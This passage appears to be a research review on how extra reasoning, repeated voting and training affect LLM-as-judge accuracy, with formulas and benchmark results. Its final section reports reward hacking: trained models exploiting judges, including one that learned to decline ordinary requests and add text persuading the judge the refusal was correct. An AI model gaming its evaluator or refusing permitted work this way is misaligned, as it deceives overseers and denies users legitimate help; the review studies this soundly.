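Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate this effect from real changes in the answers. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the answer the model would give after $T$ tokens is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau$ be the length at which a chain ends. Between a shorter length $T$ and a longer one $T'$, the accuracy $M$ of the running chains changes by

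$$M(T')-M(T)=\underbrace{E[A(T')-A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']}_{\text{answers changing}}+\underbrace{E[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']-E[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T]}_{\text{chains finishing}}$$

They applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, cutting off each chain at intervals to see what the model would answer. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among chains still running fell by 8.3 points. The answers in those chains improved by 8.5 points, but the average dropped by 16.8 because finished chains left the group. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with a gain of 20.0 points and a loss of 24.4. The pattern held across all six models they tested. But with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the interval for the change in answer accuracy ran from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 21.8, so the evidence is weaker for very long reasoning.

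This can't explain the losses in *SLMJury*, which scores every judge on the same items at both limits. It may contribute to the decline in *OSWorld-Pro*, which scores feasibility only on steps where the judge identified the right subgoal. Sol identified the right subgoal more often with more effort, so its feasibility score at maximum effort covers more steps, and the added steps are probably harder. But there are too few added steps to explain why the share it called infeasible fell by almost half.

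#### Answers that change for the worse

Models sometimes abandon a right answer even without being forced to continue. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, then generated four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.2. The model kept its answer in all four continuations at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems. Because every answer was right at the start, the test measures only the harm from continuing and excludes wrong answers that more thinking would correct.

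The same model often recovered from a bad suggestion. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and proposing another. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer at once, but 94% of the time when it could keep thinking, nearly the same as without the suggestion. A judge misled by a candidate's reasoning might also recover if it kept thinking.

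Estimates of the harm can be larger when researchers pick the best stopping point afterwards. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut six solvers' reasoning at many points and sampled 16 answers at each. On average, accuracy was 9.0 points lower at the end of a chain than at its best point, although most later steps changed nothing. Some of that gap is chance. If a model were right half the time at each of ten points, the best of the ten would appear to be right about 69% of the time with 16 samples per point. Guan and colleagues found a gap of only 1.8 points on MATH-500 but 17.0 on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which a model wavering between options can easily pick the right one. When Zhou and colleagues used the correct answers to stop each chain at its best point, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points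 for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger.

A judge with only two possible verdicts is even more likely to reach the right one by chance, so picking its best stopping point afterwards would exaggerate the harm further. The test that starts from 379 right answers avoids this problem, and researchers could adapt it to judges. They would stop Qwen2.5-3B partway through its reasoning on GSM-Plus, record its verdict, and let it continue several times from that point. They would then count verdict changes in both directions, separately for right and wrong candidate answers, to see whether further reasoning leads the judge to accept wrong answers it had rejected.

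## Whether a judge's remaining errors are random or systematic

Repeated judging can remove a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones, while longer reasoning could in principle reduce both. The benefit of extra compute in an experiment therefore depends on which kind of error the judge mostly makes, and on whether the compute was used for more verdicts or for longer reasoning before each one.

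### Splitting the error in two

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, separate the two kinds of error with a short derivation. A judge scores one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. Let $Z$ be 1 if the wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one, and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability that $Z$ is 1. Since $Z$ can only be 0 or 1, $Z^2 = Z$. The variance of $Z$ is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

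$$p = E[Z^2] = \underbrace{(E[Z])^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}_{\text{variance}} = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

A pair that the judge misranks 90% of the time contributes 0.81 of squared bias and 0.09 of variance. A pair that it misranks 10% of the time contributes 0.01 of squared bias and the same 0.09 of variance, because the judge is equally consistent on both pairs. Averaging over all pairs gives the judge's squared bias and variance, which add up to its ranking error.

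Majority voting shows how repetition affects them. Suppose the judge gives nine independent verdicts on each pair and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if at least five verdicts are wrong, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{9-j}$$

If a judge errs with probability 0.3 on half of the pairs it compares and 0.7 on the other half, a majority vote over nine independent runs changes these error rates to about 0.10 and 0.90. The average error stays at 0.5. But the judge looks far more reliable, because two separate votes agree on 82% of the pairs, while two single runs agree on only 58%.

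| Pairs | Verdicts per pair | Average error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at $p=0.3$, half at $p=0.7$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| | 9 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| | unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% at $p=0.3$, 20% at $p=0.7$ | 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| | unlimited | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second mix, voting helps because the judge is right more often than not on most pairs. Error falls towards 0.20, the share of pairs that the judge usually gets wrong. The squared bias of a single verdict does not measure this limit, because it includes some error that voting would remove from the pairs with an error rate of 0.3 and omits some that voting would add to the pairs with an error rate of 0.7.

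Running the judge twice on each pair is enough to estimate the variance, even without knowing the right answers. The two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance.

When there are only two possible verdicts, the disagreement rate also limits how much voting can improve accuracy. Voting reduces error only on pairs where $p$, the chance that a single verdict is wrong, is below one half. The reduction is at most $p$, which for those pairs is no more than the disagreement rate, $2p(1-p)$. The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* changed their verdicts about 14% of the time, so voting could raise their accuracy by at most about 14 points. The real gain would usually be much smaller.

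### Models judging their own solutions

Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each write 128 candidate solutions to every problem and rate their own solutions from 1 to 10. The problems came from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench, and a collection of puzzles called Reasoning Gym. Each model rated its candidates over many rounds, and the candidate with the highest average rating won. Buvanesh and colleagues ran the whole procedure 20 times to estimate $p$ for every pair of one right and one wrong solution.

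More rounds of scoring improved accuracy at first, but it then levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, the score of a judge that always finds a correct solution if there is one. Between 10 and 20 rounds of the best scoring method, variance (random error) fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias (systematic error) changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error.

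Squared bias can fall at first even though repetition doesn't change the judge's expected rating of each solution. When the right solution has the higher expected rating, noise can still put the wrong one ahead in a single round, and averaging over rounds makes that less likely. The plateau comes from pairs where the wrong solution has the higher expected rating, because averaging makes the judge more likely to choose it.

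Buvanesh and colleagues extend the variance trend to estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the number of rounds grows. Most of this share follows from the definitions. With enough rounds, every average rating settles, and the order of any two solutions becomes fixed unless their expected ratings are equal. Almost all of the remaining error is then bias, however good the judge is. The level at which the error settles is more informative than the share due to bias.

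Variance in the rankings fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of rounds. This trend is plausible because the order of two solutions is in doubt only while the gap between their expected ratings is small compared with the remaining noise. That noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so the number of doubtful pairs should shrink at about the same rate.

A judge doesn't have to be very biased to produce a 14.3-point gap, either. Pass@128 gives full credit if just one of 128 solutions is correct, but the judge then has to rank that solution above 127 wrong ones. If each wrong solution independently had a 1% chance of outranking it, the correct solution would come first only 28% of the time. This also helps explain why the gap grows with the number of candidates. With an earlier scoring method, GPT-OSS-20B's gap on the coding problems grew from roughly 5 points with 8 candidates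 to 11 with 128.

All of the extra compute in these curves went into repeating the ratings. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at medium reasoning effort, and Qwen3.5-4B ran in its instruct mode, which has no separate thinking phase. The plateau is good evidence that adding more ratings of the same kind eventually stops helping, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning before a single verdict would fail on the same pairs. The flat effort curves for Gemini 3.1 Pro and other judges are a different result, because those judges' reasoning did get longer.

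A test with Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same limitation. The model made eight attempts at each command-line task, and the accuracy of its choices among them levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. It also compared summaries of the attempts, so some of its persistent errors may come from details the summaries left out.

### Errors that depend on the procedure

Ratings were more biased when the model rated each solution alone than when it rated several together. Buvanesh and colleagues' method, SCORPIO, shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups of four and has the model compare and rate each group in one call. It forms new groups in every round and averages each candidate's ratings. A round with 128 candidates takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for rating each candidate alone, so the same number of calls allows more rounds.

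On the mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the best alternative's, and it matched that alternative's peak at 17% to 41% lower cost. On the coding problems, all methods peaked at about the same accuracy. Groups of eight increased the bias on code, so larger groups are not always better.

One HMMT problem shows how much a judge's rating can depend on whether it sees a solution alone or in a group. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576, but a solver that assumes every number is greater than 1 gets 576. GPT-OSS-20B made that mistake in 67 of its 128 solutions and got the right answer in only 45. When it rated one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave a 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When the same solution appeared in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20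 trials.

Averaging hundreds of separate ratings would not have corrected this error, but the model could find it. In one of the group trials, it noticed that the final answers differed, rechecked the conditions and found that the numbers only had to be positive. So an error can be systematic under one procedure and disappear under another. If the model had written a longer verdict on the solution alone, it might also have questioned the assumption, or it might have repeated the faulty algebra more carefully.

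A different judge can also remove bias. With 20 rounds of scoring, Qwen3.5-4B picked a correct solution from its own candidates on 67.6% of the mathematics problems and 57.0% of the coding problems. GPT-OSS-20B, choosing from the same candidates, reached 75.0% and 71.6%. Thinking may explain part of the difference, if GPT-OSS-20B judged at the medium effort it used elsewhere in the paper, but it is also a larger model. Another small model, Gemma-4-E4B, had about as much bias as Qwen3.5-4B on the coding problems but made different mistakes. The two disagreed about which solution was better on 13.9% of the pairs.

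### Repeated scoring on RewardBench 2

Repetition looks much more valuable in Lail and Markham's *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 rate each of the four answers to RewardBench 2 questions from 1 to 10, leaving out the Ties domain. The right answer won on 71.7% of questions with one rating per answer, and on 81.5% with the average of eight ratings, at five times the cost. Two ratings were enough for more than half of this gain, and the eighth added only 0.1 percentage points.

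Lail and Markham also tried adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters in each domain. For safety questions, for example, they instructed the judge to focus on whether the answer appropriately refuses harmful requests. This raised accuracy by 3.0 points with a single rating, and accuracy reached 83.6% when they combined it with eight ratings. They fixed the sentences before collecting data, which guards against tuning them to the results. But each sentence comes close to stating the rule behind the benchmark's labels, and a judge in ordinary use may not have such a rule.

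Much of the gain depends on how Lail and Markham treat ties. They give the judge credit only if the right answer alone has the highest rating, whereas Malik and colleagues give partial credit if it shares the highest rating. Lail and Markham also report how often ties occurred. If a tie means that no answer alone had the highest rating, then a wrong answer alone had it on every question that was neither a tie nor judged correctly.

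| GPT-5.4 | Right answer wins | Tie | Wrong answer wins | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 1.0× |
| One rating, domain criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% | 1.1× |
| Eight ratings | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 5.0× |
| Eight ratings, domain criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 5.3× |

On this reading, eight ratings nearly doubled the share of questions on which a wrong answer won. Accuracy still rose because ties became much rarer, and more of the former ties became right verdicts than wrong ones. Adding the criterion to a single rating raised accuracy by 3.0 points, exactly matching the fall in ties, while outright errors did not change.

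If ties were broken at random, a tie between the right answer and one wrong answer would yield the right answer half the time, and other ties would do so less often. If we also assume that a tie is as likely to yield the right answer with one rating as with eight, the gain from eight ratings would be between 2 and 10 points. We can't narrow that range without a record of which answers tied.

Breaking ties is still useful, because integer ratings are coarse and a single rating often hides a judge's slight preference. For example, a judge might give one answer an 8 every time and another an 8 or a 9. The effect of temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, fits this explanation. Single ratings were about equally accurate at every temperature, but the gain from averaging eight ratings grew from 4.6 points at zero to 9.8 at the highest setting. When ratings vary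 more, their average is more likely to show a slight preference.

Lail and Markham set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none" throughout, so these results don't include any benefit from thinking. The prompt asked for only a short explanation before each rating. Judging by the paper's prices and cost ratios, each reply was probably a little over a hundred tokens, so eight came to around a thousand. A single thousand-token reply would have cost about the same, but Lail and Markham did not test one. They suggest that reasoning might itself reduce the noise in ratings and so replace repetition.

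The criterion seems to work differently from repetition. It barely changed the spread of repeated ratings (0.31 compared with 0.32), so it probably changed the judge's average ratings of the answers. Such a change can reduce or increase systematic error. With eight ratings, the criterion raised GPT-5.4's score on mathematics from 74.9% to 79.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0% to 75.3%.

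### Correlated votes

The nine-verdict example assumes that the judge has the same chance of error every time and that its verdicts on a pair are otherwise independent. Across a whole test, the errors are still correlated, because some pairs are harder for the judge than others. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this correlation by having judges vote several times on the same pairs. If $e$ is a judge's average error and $\rho$ the correlation between its errors on the same pair, the variance part of its error is

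$$(1-\rho)\,e\,(1-e)$$

and the rest is squared bias. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial pairs, the correlation for Qwen3 judges was between 0.94 and 0.97. The smallest of them, with 1.7 billion parameters, was wrong on 53.7% of the pairs, and by this formula only about one point of that was random. Voting could therefore do very little. The judge's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

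Accuracy below 50% on two-way choices is a sign of systematic error, and adversarial pairs probably cause more of it than ordinary ones do. But the correlation between repeated votes also varied between model families. For judges from the Chinese company MiniMax, it was 0.66 to 0.71 on the same pairs, so more of their error was random. Yang and colleagues found that a formula assuming independent votes typically mispredicted the accuracy of repeated votes by 8 to 9 points. Allowing for the correlation cut the error to less than one point.

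Using different models as judges makes their errors less similar, but not independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the errors of ten different judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches the usual formula for the effective number of votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten votes from a single Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, the formula gives barely more than one effective vote. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons between systems looked statistically significant only if they ignored the shared errors.

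Judges may also agree with one another because the answer key is wrong or debatable. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three language models on 84 items that the decision model Jev had gotten wrong with high confidence. Each repeated 80 or 81 of the errors. One explanation Rao and Callison-Burch consider is that the criterion's wording clearly supports one answer while the human label is the other. If so, a judge that reasons for longer should reach the same "wrong" verdict with even more confidence.

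### More verdicts or longer ones

Jayarao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between repeated judging and thinking when they tested Qwen3-4B on RewardBench. Thinking raised accuracy more than ten times as much as repeated judging did, and it used less computation. More votes might have narrowed the gap a little, but its size suggests that most of this judge's errors in short verdicts were systematic, and that thinking corrected many of them.

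That result compares thinking with very little thinking. The balance between random and systematic errors could be different for a judge that already reasons at length, since the easier systematic errors may be gone and longer reasoning gives its verdicts more chances to vary. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests both longer reasoning and combining several verdicts, using judges trained to reason before choosing between two answers. On RewardBench, combining 16 verdicts raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8% and the 32-billion-parameter judge's from 91.2% to 91.9%. Longer reasoning also raised accuracy at both sizes. But the paper doesn't compare the two methods at equal numbers of tokens, and its short reasoning limits cut the judges off before they had finished.

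Voting removed 38% of the smaller judge's errors in Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, but only 3% in Safety and 4% in Chat Hard, so a larger share of its Reasoning errors was random. A judge may not repeat a slip in a calculation on its next attempt, but it will probably repeat an error that comes from a mistaken idea of when to refuse a request. Thinking also helped judges most in mathematics and code in several earlier comparisons, so voting over repeated judgments might provide some of the same benefit.

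A fairly simple test would be to have GPT-OSS-20B judge the same pairs at low, medium and high effort, with 20 verdicts per pair at each level. If longer reasoning corrects systematic errors, the judge should usually be right at high effort on pairs it usually gets wrong at low effort. If longer reasoning only makes the verdicts more consistent, the judge should still usually get those pairs wrong, and a vote among several low-effort verdicts should do just as well as one high-effort verdict that uses the same total number of tokens.

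Studies of solvers disagree about whether parallel or sequential reasoning makes better use of compute. At a budget of 16,000 tokens, Ghosal and colleagues found that several parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than a single attempt repeatedly extended with "Wait". *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared parallel attempts with attempts that build on earlier ones, using five open models and three reasoning benchmarks. With the same compute, the sequential attempts did better in 95.6% of configurations. The results may differ because revising an earlier attempt gives the model something specific to improve, while "Wait" only stops it from finishing.

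Even a clear finding about solvers might not apply to judges, because voting works differently for the two. A solver's right answer can win with 40% of the votes if its wrong answers are all different. A judge choosing between two answers has only one way to be wrong, so its right verdict needs more than half the votes. Solvers lose this advantage when they keep making the same mistake, as GPT-OSS-20B did on the HMMT problem, where the wrong answer 576 would have beaten the right one by 67 votes to 45.

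## Whether training a model to judge changes the return

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The models therefore get plenty of practice using extra tokens to find an answer, but perhaps very little using them to compare two answers. If longer thinking improves their judging only slightly, this lack of practice might be the reason, and training them on judgments could help.

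*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this by comparing two Llama models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 long chains of reasoning from its R1 model. On JudgeBench, the fine-tuned versions did slightly worse than the originals, scoring 46.0% against 48.6% at 70 billion parameters and 30.5% against 32.3% at 8 billion. But they did 11 and 15 points better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. R1 itself scored 68.9% on JudgeBench, more than any judge Whitehouse and colleagues trained. General training in reasoning can evidently produce a good judge, at least in a much larger model.

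### How the training works

Training a judge requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. For mathematics, Whitehouse and colleagues pair a solution that reaches the right answer with one that doesn't. Ordinary requests have no answer key, so the researchers have a language model alter the request and answer the altered version. That answer can be fluent but should fit the original request less well. They made 5,000 mathematics pairs and 17,000 pairs from real conversations.

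The judge reads a pair, writes some reasoning and gives a verdict. It makes five attempts at each pair, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, then compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

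Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. If three of the five attempts reach the right verdict, those three get about +0.8 and the other two about −1.2. Training makes every token in the better attempts more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely.

If all five verdicts are the same, every $A_i$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The method therefore works best on pairs that the judge sometimes gets right. When the error is fully systematic, so that the judge gets a pair wrong every time, it can improve on that pair only through what it learns from other pairs.

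Lucky guesses are a bigger problem in training a judge than in training a solver, because a judge that guesses between two answers gets the reward half the time, whatever it wrote beforehand. One remedy is to show each pair in both orders and give the reward only if both verdicts are right, so that guessing is rewarded less often and always choosing the first answer is never rewarded. The main J1 judges saw both orders but received a separate reward for each. A variant of the 8B judge that was rewarded only when both verdicts were right scored 45.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 42.0% for the main version.

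*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the training algorithm to make the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. The judge makes 32 attempts at each pair, 16 in each order. If it always picks the first answer, all its verdicts are right in one order and wrong in the other, so comparing attempts within each order teaches it nothing. Comparing all 32 attempts gives the right verdicts +1 and the wrong ones −1, so the judge can learn to stop relying on position. *J4R* adds the two comparisons together. Its judge reached 56.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 52.0% for ordinary GRPO on the same questions. The comparison across orders did not raise the score when used alone.

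Practice seems to have helped more than imitation. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on judgments written by Llama-3.1-70B, its JudgeBench score fell from 49.1% to 42.9%, though this may be because Llama-3.1-70B was too weak at judging difficult reasoning.

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a judge to imitate explanations that R1 wrote for 707 difficult pairs, then train it with reinforcement learning on existing sets of human preferences. In one version, the judge also earns a reward for estimating how much better the preferred answer is.

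### What the scores gain

On JudgeBench, training raised consistent accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Plain accuracy, where one can work it out, rose much less.

| Judge | Starting model | Consistent accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, compares two answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3 → 42.0 | 54.9 → 57.3 |
| J1, must be right in both orders | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3 → 45.4 | 54.9 → 58.5 |
| J1, scores each answer separately | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3 → 57.7 | 59.8 → 61.7 |
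| J1, compares two answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 48.6 → 60.0 | – → 70.8 |
| J4R | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 → 52.3 | – |
| J4R | CompassJudger-7B | 49.1 → 56.9 | 64.7 → 66.3 |

(For the judge that scores answers separately, plain accuracy counts a tie as half right.)

Most of the measured gain comes from fewer ties, which are pairs where the judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. Assuming every verdict was readable, CompassJudger-7B started with 172 pairs right in both orders, 69 wrong in both and 109 where its verdict changed. After training, the counts were 199, 85 and 66. The net effect was 43 fewer ties, with 27 more pairs consistently right and 16 more consistently wrong.

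Scoring each answer separately helped Llama-3.1-8B more than training it to compare answers did. The untrained model's consistent accuracy was 14 points higher when it scored answers separately than when it compared them, because a judge that sees one answer at a time can't favor the one shown first.

Training improved discrimination much more on RewardBench, where Whitehouse and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in a single random order. J1 raised accuracy there from 69.5% to 85.7% for the 8B model and from 85.4% to 93.3% for the 70B model. The 8B judge gained 34 points in Chat Hard, 21 in Safety and 9 in Reasoning. Thinking helps untrained judges in roughly the opposite order, most in mathematics and code. Training may therefore mostly teach a judge which answers people prefer and when a model should refuse, which it can't work out by thinking for longer. Whitehouse and colleagues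 also chose their final models by their RewardBench scores, which probably inflated those scores somewhat.

Huang and colleagues report gains on the same benchmark from 68.8% to 84.1% for Llama-3-8B, from 77.4% to 85.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.5% to 90.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. The higher score in each pair is the better result from two training methods. None of these three papers reports scores on RewardBench 2.

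### Whether thinking pays more after training

A trained judge can be more accurate at every thinking budget without gaining any more from a larger one. To find out whether training changes the return, one has to test the judge before and after training, each time at a small and a large budget. With $U$ for the untrained judge's accuracy and $T$ for the trained judge's, the change in the return is

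$$(T_{\text{large}} - T_{\text{small}}) - (U_{\text{large}} - U_{\text{small}})$$

Because training leaves fewer errors to correct, it is worth comparing the share of errors removed as well. Here is how the results might look:

| Hypothetical judge | Small budget | Large budget | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 68% | 20% |
| Trained, same return | 70% | 76% | 20% |
| Trained, higher return | 70% | 82% | 40% |

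The trained judge in the middle row gains fewer points from the larger budget than the untrained one, but both eliminate the same share of their errors.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, come closest to this design, although they compare reasoning with no reasoning instead of two budgets. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts as correct and trained Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues also report results with and without written reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares its reasoning judge, only after training, with DirectJudge, which has the same starting model and training data but gives its verdict immediately.

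| Judge | Test | Untrained, without → with reasoning | Trained, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Liu and colleagues) | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | 79.8 → 85.0 | 90.0 → 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Huang and colleagues) | RewardBench | 77.4 → 77.5 | 77.0 → 82.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (Huang and colleagues) | RewardBench | 68.8 → 58.8 | 72.2 → 81.1 |
| 7B judge (*Reward Reasoning Model*) | RewardBench | – | 80.2 → 82.2 |
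| 32B judge (*Reward Reasoning Model*) | RewardBench | – | 90.4 → 91.2 |

Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 5 points both before and after training, but the share of errors it removed rose from 26% to 48%. That rise could still be chance if the test had about 738 items, the number Liu and colleagues used to test judges that score single answers. The trained judges also differed in their training data, since the one that reasons was trained on GPT-OSS-120B's full reasoning and the other only on its verdicts.

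When the judges instead scored one answer at a time from 0 to 9, training considerably reduced the benefit of reasoning. Without reasoning, training raised Qwen3-14B's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, corrected for chance, from 41.7 to 87.8 out of 100. Much of an untrained judge's disagreement with GPT-OSS-120B may come from using the scale differently, which training examples can correct.

Llama-3-8B provides the strongest support for the idea that judges lack practice. The untrained model scored 10 points lower when it wrote out its reasoning, while the trained model that reasoned scored 9 points higher than the trained model that didn't. But the one that reasoned had also gone through reinforcement learning, while the other had only learned to imitate verdicts. When Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of judge by imitation, reasoning made no difference for Llama and added 2.7 points for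 Qwen. Training seems to have stopped reasoning from lowering Llama's score, but it is less clear that training made reasoning helpful.

The overall gains in *Reward Reasoning Model* were small, but they differed widely between subjects. In mathematics and code, reasoning raised the trained 7B judge's accuracy from 79.5% to 90.0% and the 32B judge's from 90.9% to 98.3%. It lowered the 7B judge's accuracy by nearly 5 points in Safety and the 32B judge's by 4 points in Chat Hard. So even after judges were trained on the same preferences, thinking helped mainly in subjects with problems to solve.

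#### Varying the length

Fewer experiments vary how much a trained judge thinks. *Reward Reasoning Model* tests judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters at different token limits for thinking, and all three improved on RewardBench as the limit rose. The judges could use only a small number of tokens after the thinking phase, so they could not continue reasoning there. *RM-R1* (2025) compares limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens for a 14-billion-parameter judge and also reports a benefit from long reasoning.

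Both experiments show that trained judges can benefit from more tokens, but neither compares that benefit with an untrained judge's. In such a comparison, cutting off the judges' thinking early could make the trained judge's curve look steeper just by lowering its starting point.

Liu and colleagues avoid the cut-off by training three separate Qwen3-8B judges, one for each length, on reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B produced at low, medium and high effort.

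| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Each step up in effort used nearly five times as many tokens. The first removed 30% of the remaining disagreement and the second removed 24%, a steady return with little sign of levelling off below 1,000 tokens. However, GPT-OSS-120B produced the reference scores at high effort, so the high-effort judge was trained on the same kind of reasoning that produced the labels. Part of its advantage may come from imitating that model more closely.

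Trained judges often settle on fairly short reasoning unless pushed to write more. Most J1 judges that compare two answers converged on about 500 tokens during training, and J4R averages 270 on JudgeBench. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 14B judge from *RM-R1* wrote about 1,600 tokens per verdict and scored 46.9%, ten points below J4R. The two judges are different models with different training, so length alone can't explain the gap.

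Researchers also disagree about how long the examples that judges learn to imitate should be. *Think-RM* (2025) generates several chains of reasoning for each pair and keeps the longest one that reaches the right verdict, because long chains contain more self-checking. Huang and colleagues instead discard R1's long reasoning and keep only the explanation that follows it, on the theory that one key factor is often enough to decide between two answers. With these shorter examples, their Llama judge reached 84.1% on RewardBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 78.7% when they kept the long reasoning. They trained their judge on everyday preferences, though, and a judge of difficult proofs might need the reasoning they discarded.

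### Gains from more samples

Some of the best-known results on giving trained judges more compute come from repeated judging and don't measure the effect of longer reasoning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own criteria for each question, critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded examples that the model always got right, then trained it with rewards for ranking the best answer first. The "scaling" in the title means running the judge up to 32 times and adding up the scores.

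Adding scores across runs makes ties rarer, as averaging did for GPT-5.4's ratings. The judge also writes new criteria in each run, so it may consider something it missed before. A second trained model filters out poor critiques. According to figures that Whitehouse and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-GRM's RewardBench accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.4% with 32 runs and this filter, though some of that gain comes from the extra model.

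In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues found that sampling a trained judge repeatedly helped much more when it scored answers separately than when it compared them. On a large set of preference and correctness tests, using 32 verdicts raised the 70B judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 70.4% when it compared two answers. When it scored answers separately, averaging 32 scores raised accuracy from 57.8% to 70.0%. Before averaging, the scoring judge often gave both answers the same score, so much of its larger gain probably came from breaking ties. The study did not vary the length of the judges' reasoning.

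Majority voting also helped J4R about as much as its training had, raising its JudgeBench score from 56.9% to 62.0% with four votes, 64.1% with nine and 64.9% with thirty. Thirty votes took about as much computation as one verdict from the 32B *RM-R1* judge, which scored 54.3%. Xu and colleagues don't report how voting would have affected the judge before training. It might have provided some of the steadiness that training did, though not where the judge consistently favored the first answer.

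### Training other models with a reasoning judge

A judge that scores well on a benchmark may still work poorly for training another model. The model being trained produces many answers and learns from the judge's scores, so it can find and exploit weaknesses in the judge that never appear in a benchmark's fixed set of answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. The risk is greatest for tasks such as creative writing, which have no answer key to check the scores against.

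Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a judge better at training other models. They used their trained Qwen3 judges to reward three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for answers to general requests. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the models' answers to 1,000 new requests. The judges had learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's scores, so a gap between its scores and a judge's indicates that a model has exploited that judge.

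Every model trained with a judge that doesn't reason was exploiting that judge by the end of training. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it, even at 14B parameters. When models were trained with 4B and 8B judges that reason, GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

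Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the answers and found that the apparent success was also reward hacking. In every one, the Llama model had learned to decline an ordinary request and add text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. Adding a warning about this to GPT-OSS-120B's instructions did not help.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, just above DeepSeek's R1. Another version, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored about as well as OpenAI's o3 on both creative writing and difficult prompts. Judging by the scores alone, the reasoning judges had produced excellent models.

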